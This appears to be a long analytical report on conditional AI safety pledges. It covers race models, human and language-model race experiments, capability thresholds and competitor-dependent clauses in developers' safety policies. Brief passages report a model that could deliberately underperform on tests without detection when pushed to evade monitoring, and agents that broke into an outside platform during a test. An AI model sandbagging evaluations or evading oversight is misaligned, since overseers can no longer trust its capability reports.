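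### Slowing down without a condition

In the one-round table, an unconditional pause does not change the rival's temptation to race. The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more favorable to unconditional pledges. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival.

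The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists teach, reports in its account of their work that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all the companies may end up better off.

The result differs from the table's because these firms choose how fast to go, and each firm's best speed depends on how fast the others are going. When one firm slows, the others are under less pressure to keep up and can put more into safety. If real developers behave like this, an unconditional pledge has large practical advantages. The pledger doesn't have to monitor anyone, can't be misled by a false alarm, and gives no rival a condition to exploit.

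According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account, firms only "sometimes" benefit from such commitments, and the paper's abstract says only that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. The commitment also has to be credible, and a company that has persuaded its competitors to slow down may be tempted to speed up again.

Firms also put a larger share of their resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Past a critical market size, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. With that many firms racing, one company's restraint would probably change little.

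In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Once the number of firms passes the critical size, it raises the risk of catastrophe. A pledger's offer of computing power in return for good conduct could therefore help or harm, depending on the number of competitors.

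### A laggard facing a paused leader

Roussel and colleagues' model shows how an unconditional pause can go wrong. Two states each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. The key quantity is C, the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

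The model's formulas give two thresholds for C, assuming that the winner takes all and the more capable state is fairly sure to win. When C is above about 1.6, two evenly matched states will each pause if the other does. Pausing while the other races makes sense only when C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and a matching pledge can provide that assurance. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, because racing is then less likely to decide the outcome.

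Now give one state a lead large enough that it wins 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice, and set C at 3. The payoffs, worked out from the same formulas, are:

| | Laggard's payoff | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Both race | −0.35 | 0.30 |

If the leader pauses unconditionally, the laggard races because its payoff is 0.03 higher than if it also pauses. Racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which just outweighs the added danger. If the leader instead pledged to race whenever the laggard did, and the laggard believed it, racing would lower the laggard's payoff by 0.47. But once the laggard is racing, the leader gets 0.45 by staying paused and 0.30 by racing too, so the laggard has good reason not to believe the pledge, as in the game of chicken.

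The Chicago model and this one lead to opposite advice about unconditional restraint, partly because the Chicago firms adjust by degrees, while a state in this model either pauses completely or races. Which model is more accurate depends on the rival and its possible responses, and neither includes data on that.

No one knows what value of C governments have in mind, either. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't provide a value of C to compare with 1.6 or 3. Each state in the model also chooses only once, so the model can't show a laggard changing its mind after watching the leader pause for a year.

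### Pledges backed by sanctions

A pledge can also carry a penalty for those who sign it and then cheat. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this in an evolutionary model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Players in a large population meet in pairs, and the strategies that earn more become more common because players copy them rather than calculating their own best move.

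In the model, players race in pairs, and developing safely is slower and more expensive than developing unsafely. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a winner who developed unsafely may lose everything in a setback. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback. Below 33 percent, taking the risk is best for the players as a group and also spreads by itself. Above 78 percent, playing safe is best for the group and spreads by itself. Between 33 and 78 percent, the group would do better playing safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads.

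Han and colleagues let players agree beforehand to develop safely. The agreement binds only if both sign. Some players refuse to sign and develop as they like, and others sign but develop unsafely anyway. Players using one strategy combine a matching pledge with a sanction. They sign, play safe if their partner also signs, play unsafe if their partner refuses, and punish a partner who signs and cheats. Punishment slows both the cheater and the punisher.

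In the lower part of the middle zone, this strategy comes to dominate. Refusing to sign brings no advantage against players who use it, because the release condition lets them play unsafe too, while two players who both use it get the better joint result. When the risk of a setback is higher, players who always play safe and sign nothing take over, because restraint then benefits them even without a pledge.

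The sanction has to slow the cheat more than the punisher. When it reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the cheat's by 1, players in the middle zone mostly play safe. When it slows both equally, cheats who sign and then break their word appear in the population. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, though a weaker penalty again produces less safety in the middle zone.

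Players who never signed go unpunished in this model, and Han and colleagues consider this a strength. Punishing all unsafe development would suppress it even when the risk is low, where they think society gains from bold innovation. But they measure what is collectively best only by the players' own payoffs, and in their model a setback harms only the player who took the risk. If a failure can also hurt the rival or the public, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, leaving non-signers unpunished is much harder to defend.

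Two other assumptions limit how far the model applies to frontier AI. In the model, signers always find out when a partner has cheated, and good strategies spread through imitation in a population of 100 players. The frontier has a handful of companies that may get only one or two chances to learn.

### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Fernández Domingos and Han in July 2026, reports an experiment in which people played a related game. Participants were paired online, and each acted for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after round five and after each later round.

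Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. The winner could then lose everything in a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of this, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Both of the experiment's main preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent barely changed the share of Unsafe choices, which went from 55.8 to 56.4 percent. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played.

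When the maximum risk was 10 percent, the Unsafe share was higher, at 64.0 percent, a small to moderate effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and some of the difference may come from who took part. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum risk.

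In analyses that the researchers had not planned, people tended to follow their opponent. Among those who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe, which would, for example, raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. This may partly be because some pairs were more aggressive throughout. The statistical model that the researchers had specified in advance allows for such differences between pairs and gives odds only about 1.3 times as high, just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

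The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association is barely statistically significant when the analysis adjusts for each person's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that averages over the players' previous moves, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment is therefore too weak a basis for a drafter to claim that laggards cut corners.

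The tendency to follow an opponent gives some support to matching, since it suggests that people may respond to restraint with restraint even without a formal pledge. It also suggests that one unsafe move, or a false report of one, could lead to more.

Nobody in the experiment made a pledge. Players couldn't talk, and they saw every move as soon as the round ended, so the game can't show whether a conditional commitment would have restrained anyone. It also left out shared danger, because a reckless winner risked only their own earnings. A company board deciding about a catastrophe that could affect everyone has different reasons for caution, and far more at stake than the £2 in the experiment.

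### Language models playing the race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, a team that included both experimenters, reported results from the same game with language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* compared 420 sequences of play from seven models with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

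Players with similar average rates may respond quite differently to a rival. GPT-5.4-nano's rate is almost the same as people's, but when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. This difference matters for matching pledges, which work through the rival's response to what the pledger does.

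Such figures are easy to misread as reciprocity. For Claude Opus 5, the opponent's last move carried 43 percent of the weight, but Opus almost always chose Unsafe when the setback risk was low and almost never did when it was high. Both players in a race were copies of the same model, so the opponent's last move mainly indicated which risk level they were in.

Telling a model to act as a risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested. Among people, measured risk attitude had practically no correlation with Unsafe play.

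Pham and colleagues also ran the game with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. Under risk-tolerant instructions the order reversed, probably because Unsafe moves are faster, so a model that makes many of them tends to be in front.

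It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The team reports a full test only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Testing a pledge on simulated rivals is far cheaper than recruiting people, but on this evidence the result would depend heavily on which model played the rival and how the drafter described the rival's character.

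The game theory also predicted people's behaviour poorly. Pham and colleagues report that the evolutionary model built for this game, at its main setting, predicts 99 percent Unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. People's behaviour hardly changed between the middle and highest levels. Real rivals may respond just as weakly to a penalty that a model predicts will be decisive, so a pledge that only just brings the calculated incentive gap below zero leaves little room for error.

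## Choosing capability triggers that do not reward looking away

While the models in the previous section depend on how a rival behaves, an if-then commitment depends on a fact about the pledger's own AI model. The pledger usually looks for that fact itself, so a developer that would lose by finding it has a reason not to look very hard.

### From threshold to pause

In Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer first names a *capability threshold*, which he calls a tripwire. This is an ability that would make a model too dangerous to run without extra safeguards. In his example, a model coaches someone in making a weapon of mass destruction. The user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Karnofsky suggests drawing the line at a chance of success above 10 percent.

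The developer then tests for the ability. The ideal experiment would let amateurs build the weapon, so nobody can run it. Developers can have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive, so they mostly ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably can't do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be able to.

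If the model has the ability, the developer must stop users from extracting the dangerous advice and stop terrorists from stealing the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. He presented the scheme as an experiment that regulators might later adopt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has since counted twelve companies with published policies.

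OpenAI went through most of these steps in 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new standard. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Astra two days later with limits on the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

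So a company with strong commercial reasons to overlook its own trigger still activated it. The timing may have helped. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks to secure its systems. Overlooking a dangerous hacking ability right after that would have harmed the company far more than usual.

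### What a developer gains by not looking

The incentive gap from the earlier sections also measures the temptation not to test. Here the pledger takes the rival's place, and failing to test is the unwanted conduct. Suppose a developer sees a 30 percent chance that its new model is over a threshold. If it is, safeguards and delay would cost the developer 10, while running the model without safeguards would cost it 4 in expected lawsuits and lost customers, not counting the public's losses. A thorough test costs 0.5. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier tables.

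Without a pledge, the developer would skip the safeguards whatever the test found, since adding them costs 10 and lacking them costs at most 4. Testing then wastes 0.5, so the gap is +0.5. If the developer has pledged to add safeguards when a test finds the ability, testing costs 0.5 plus 30 percent of 10, or 3.5. Not testing costs 30 percent of 4, or 1.2, so the gap rises to +2.3.

In general, the pledge adds p(S − H) to the gap, where p is the chance that the model is over the threshold, S is the cost of the safeguards and H is what the developer itself loses by going without them. If H is larger than S, the developer would add the safeguards anyway, and the pledge changes nothing. If S is larger, the pledge requires safeguards the developer would not otherwise add, which makes ignorance more valuable. A bare if-then commitment is therefore perverse with respect to testing, by the definition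 used so far, whenever it has any effect.

Safeguards can require substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring the company's models required roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored, and reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems.

### Late and weak tests

Testing late or badly has much the same effect as refusing to test. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in October 2024 reviewed its first year under its own policy. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates, the company completed its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company had not designed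 its tests to establish the promised safety buffer for a sixfold scale-up of the model.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and a company trying to hide them would be unlikely to have published them. But the missing techniques tend to raise a model's score, so leaving them out made the threshold look further away. Anthropic also responded to the late tests partly by extending the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse.

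The trigger for testing can leave gaps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and another later only if the model has changed enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The company also checks models at other points "as appropriate", so it decides for itself when to test unreleased models.

Even an honest developer may get a falsely low score, because the model can underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without being caught. Scores can also be too high. In one hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given but succeeded by recalling a different, publicly known one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that Astra's perfect score on that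 set of tests may be inflated.

### Stopping just below the line

A single threshold also rewards a developer for keeping a model just under it. In the example above, doing so saves the developer 10 in safeguards. Some of this is the restraint the pledge was meant to produce, but the danger seldom starts at the threshold, so a model slightly below it may be nearly as dangerous as one slightly above.

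OpenAI tests for Critical biological ability by having the model predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. These predictions are a proxy for the ability to design something harmful, which shows how imprecise a capability threshold can be.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
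| How mutations change a protein's activity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to set for three of the four tests. It drew on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. Nothing suggests that it held Astra back to stay under them. On the first test, where Astra came closest to the threshold, its predecessor had scored almost the same. For three of the tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra trained to help with requests that the public version would refuse, which guards against one source of falsely low scores. Still, OpenAI chose the tests, set the thresholds and did the grading.

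Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests show a model getting close to the dangerous level. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose. When a model reaches one, the company investigates, and it may move the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk is acceptable. This makes sense if the threshold was badly set, but it also lets a developer respond to a warning by changing what triggers it.

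### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as dangerous

The two companies set their capability thresholds differently. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Critical: helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
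| AI research | High and Critical levels for self-improvement | Critical: has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |
| Manipulating people | No tracked category | Exploratory critical level |
| When safeguards apply | High: before deployment. Critical: during development too | Misuse: before external deployment. AI research: before risky internal use too. Both: weight security during further development |

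OpenAI's cyber threshold describes acts that a tester can watch for. Google DeepMind's describes a consequence, so applying it means estimating who would use the model and how well defenders would cope. The consequence is closer to what the public cares about, but having to estimate it gives an optimistic assessor more room to conclude that the threshold has not been met. OpenAI's wording also requires some judgment, since an assessor has to decide how many systems count as "many".

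Google DeepMind's first research threshold applies only after a model has accelerated AI progress, so any earlier warning must come from the alert threshold below it. The company also treats its own speed of progress as evidence, reasoning that no outsider is likely to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does. This avoids the problem of weak tests, but outsiders can't easily check the evidence.

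The most direct way to avoid a threshold is to drop the category it covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced and thought that the need for a wider social response did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

### Moving the line as models approach it

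The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the fullest public record of how thresholds change. The 2023 policy made the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stricter safeguards. The company explained that it had chosen the trigger while still working out the threats, and now believed that the ability, at the level first considered, didn't call for the stricter standard.

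In the same revision, Anthropic dropped several numerical rules for testing, including the sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1 percent of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. It replaced them with more general requirements, writing that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to define. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy that set the threshold at compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, which might be easier to reach.

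In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it plausibly causes the doubled pace. Under the July wording, a model does not meet the second condition if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose models have been improving ninefold a year, and the rate would have fallen to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, since two threefold improvements make a ninefold one, but the condition is not met because the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady trend gives less reason to expect. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

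*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, objects that the old policy aimed to contain models that might copy themselves out of the company's control, while the new one covered only security against theft. In the 2026 revision, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pledge to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, expects that revision's move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but points out that the company could always revise the policy.

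The record fits both readings. Anthropic also added thresholds, for AI research in 2024 and for help to state weapons programmes in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. A company that was only trying to escape its duties would not have done this. But the autonomy and July changes both made a trigger harder to set off, and the July change came after Anthropic had said it was struggling to show that its models were below the threshold. Crossing that threshold makes outside review compulsory if the company has heavily redacted its risk report, and it makes the company's commitments about competitors apply. A competitor deciding how far to rely on the pledge doesn't need to settle Anthropic's motives, because whatever they are, the company can move the threshold while a model is approaching it.

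OpenAI also changed its rules as its models approached the threshold, though it began by adding rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted at the time that the 2025 version did not specify the response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore worked out many of the required safeguards in August 2026, after it had built Astra, and decided within four weeks that Astra met them. The safeguards were substantial, but an if-then commitment promises very little in advance if the company specifies its response only after the condition is met.

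### Rivals with no trigger

Karnofsky worried that responsible developers would keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. A capability trigger gives such a rival an advantage, because racing benefits the rival more while the pledger pauses. But like the unconditional pause in the running example, it doesn't widen the rival's incentive gap. The advantage still hurts the pledger, and developers may refuse to adopt triggers because of it.

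Concealment is more troubling because a rival that has made the same pledge and quietly crosses the same threshold avoids the safeguards, keeps its reputation for caution, and gains customers while the honest company pauses. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them. A competitor with an equally capable model could have said nothing and kept to its schedule. There is no public evidence that any did, but successful concealment would leave none.

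Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would free a developer from its commitments if someone outside the system was about to build a more capable model. This protects the developer by making its safety duties depend on competitors, which creates other problems. He also pointed out that strong security reduces the advantage, since a reckless actor that can steal a careful developer's model doesn't need to build one.

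### What each remedy costs

The simplest fix is to require safeguards by default, unless the developer can make an affirmative case that the model is below the threshold. The developer then loses the full 10 if it doesn't test and still loses 3.5 if it does, so the advantage of not testing falls from +2.3 to −6.5. Anthropic adopted this rule in October 2024, and OpenAI followed the same logic when it acted on Astra because it could not rule out the dangerous ability.

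Under this rule, some harmless models get expensive safeguards, and more will as models improve, because it becomes harder to make a strong case that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Karnofsky thinks nobody will ever fully rule one out. If the developer can satisfy the rule with a weak test that any model would pass, it loses 0.5 on the test and an expected 1.2 from the danger, which is 1.8 less than it would lose with an honest test. When Anthropic adopted affirmative cases, it accepted the burden of proof but gave up tests specified in advance, so it gained discretion over the evidence.

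Fixed testing dates make delay visible, as Anthropic's three-day lapse showed. The company found that a three-month schedule led its teams to test often at the expense of developing better methods, so it moved to testing every six months or every fourfold increase in effective computing power, whichever came first. Under its current policy, it promises a risk report every three to six months, and a further analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start only when the company makes that finding, so a developer can postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide whether the risks are greater.

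Outside testers can deter a developer from using a weak test, and the better they are at finding the dangerous ability, the smaller the penalty needs to be. Suppose they would find it half the time, and the developer would then have to add the safeguards after all. With the numbers above, any penalty larger than 6 would mean that choosing the weak test would leave the developer worse off on average. If the testers would find the ability 90 percent of the time, a penalty of about 0.7 would be enough.

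OpenAI had SecureBio, a non-profit, test Astra's biological abilities and a firm called Irregular test its hacking abilities, but kept the final decision. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should make that decision. By its count, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in the published safety report for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Outside evaluation is especially important in that category because a developer's own staff benefit most from the capability.

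Outside testing takes time and requires access to dangerous versions of a model, which the testers must then protect. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days and bars those with a financial interest in the company, but notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. A tester that depends on developers for most of its income may be reluctant to fail them. Embedded evaluators would have closer access but would need to be just as independent.

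When duties increase in steps, a developer gains less by stopping just below a threshold. If the safeguards costing 10 came in five equal steps, a developer would save only 2 by staying below the next one. Under Google DeepMind's tracked levels, for example, a model capable enough to get around basic oversight faces periodic risk reviews well before it can automate research. Anthropic has also suggested that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

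More steps mean more tests to design and more boundaries to argue over, and the lowest steps burden models that may do no harm. Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws, at a time when AI-assisted attacks were increasing.

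## Clauses that make a company's safety duties depend on competitors

A developer that stops at a capability threshold takes on all the disadvantages of stopping, while its competitors can carry on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all responded by adding clauses to their safety policies that make their duties depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's clause is the most detailed, and it replaced a promise to pause.

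### From a promise to pause to three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says that in September 2023 the company made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. The first group includes its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and the second includes security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights.

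Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument assumes that competitors would not slow down in response. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model they do slow down, while in Roussel and colleagues' model a laggard may take the chance to race. Anthropic's policy offers no evidence about which model is closer to the truth.

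In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the exception in Anthropic's old promise back to the 2023 policy. That policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

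Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's old commitments were all conditional in principle, and that the main change is the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor was careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters most when Anthropic can't tell what a competitor is doing. Suppose it finds out the truth about a competitor's safeguards 40 percent of the time and otherwise learns nothing. The payoffs below come from the running example, with carelessness replacing racing and care replacing pausing.

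| | Strong safeguards unless the competitor proves careless | Strong safeguards only if the competitor proves careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that Anthropic is careful if the competitor is careful** | 100% | 40% |
| **Chance that Anthropic is careful if the competitor is careless** | 60% | 0% |
| **Competitor's payoff if careless** | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| **Competitor's payoff if careful** | 3.0 | 1.2 |
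| **Incentive gap** | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The competitor has the same slight incentive to be careful under both rules, though the strength of that incentive could differ between the rules with other payoffs. Anthropic's own conduct does change. Under the second rule, Anthropic is careless 60 percent of the time when the competitor is careful, because it could not confirm that the competitor was careful.

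Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets out three scenarios in Appendix A. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an August risk report was the latest dated entry on the company's policy page as of November 12, so version 3.4 appears to have been current on that date.

| Scenario | Condition | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
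| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it meets or exceeds their overall level of risk reduction |
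| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research described in the previous section. Anthropic does not commit to a delay if it reaches that threshold alongside several competitors and one of them has weak safeguards, even though it gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April 2026 it added that it may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

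### A lead that ends when a rival catches up

The first scenario applies when a competitor is behind. In the running example, the gap is +1 if Anthropic never pauses. Suppose Anthropic delays under the clause, and would keep delaying for the whole period if the competitor held back. Holding back is then worth 3 to the competitor. Racing is worth 4 until Anthropic notices that its lead is gone and resumes, and 1 after that. If s is the share of the period before Anthropic resumes, racing is worth 1 + 3s on average, so the gap is 3s − 2.

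That gap can't exceed +1, so the clause does not reward this competitor for catching up. It deters the competitor from racing if Anthropic would resume within the first two-thirds of the period. At worst, Anthropic never notices, and the clause works no better than an unconditional pause.

The result is different for a competitor that resents being second, such as the one in the earlier example, which valued a joint pause at only 0.5. Its gap under the clause is 0.5 + 3s, which is larger than +1 if Anthropic waits for more than a sixth of the period. The condition is perverse for this competitor because it catches up while Anthropic waits.

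Once the competitor draws level, the first promise lapses, but the second can take over if every company near the threshold has a strong case that its models are safe. Anthropic may therefore stay restrained if the competitor has good safeguards, but it is released from both promises if the competitor has been careless. This is a good incentive, and it allows the pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the follower draws level and both firms then pace.

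The clause also gives competitors a reason to hide their progress. Suppose Anthropic resumes racing after 40 percent of the period if a competitor catches up openly, but only after 90 percent if the competitor hides its progress. Racing openly is then worth 2.2 to the competitor, and racing secretly is worth 3.7. If Anthropic never paused, secrecy would gain the competitor nothing in this example, because Anthropic would be racing anyway.

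The requirement for "clear evidence" limits that reward. If a competitor merely stays silent, Anthropic remains uncertain and has no duty to delay. To gain from the clause, the competitor would have to convincingly appear far behind at a time when every other competitor did too. But developers have commercial reasons to appear close to the frontier, since investors and customers like to hear that they are.

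The drawback is that such a strict condition will rarely apply, because the evidence is hard to obtain. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company's private data. But Anthropic redacted from the public version most of what METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's competitors have the same reason to keep such evidence from Anthropic.

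Access to Anthropic's private figures also did not settle whether its models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that they had by July 15. Zinner reports that METR calculated from these figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it. If specialists with inside access can't be sure about one company, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence about several others it cannot inspect.

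On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, as Zinner points out, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below the threshold. Appendix A concerns models, so the first scenario depends on whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" one that qualifies, and the prospectus gives no date. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind was close behind.

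The clause also gives Anthropic a reason not to learn much about its competitors. The duty starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence, but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under this rule, a company that wanted to avoid delay would benefit from not finding out where its competitors stand, much as a developer may prefer not to test its own model.

### One careless competitor

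With one competitor and good evidence, the second scenario works like the matching pledge in the running example. The gap is −2, so the competitor does better by being careful.

If another competitor is careless whatever anyone else does, it frees Anthropic from the promise, and the first competitor's gap returns to +1, its value without any pledge. The careless company has disabled the clause for everyone, but the clause has not made carelessness more attractive.

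A secretive company with excellent safeguards can also void the promise, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about "all competitors" in the group. The group includes only companies that have a highly capable model or will soon have one, so a reckless developer far from the frontier doesn't count. But each additional company that approaches that threshold could void the promise.

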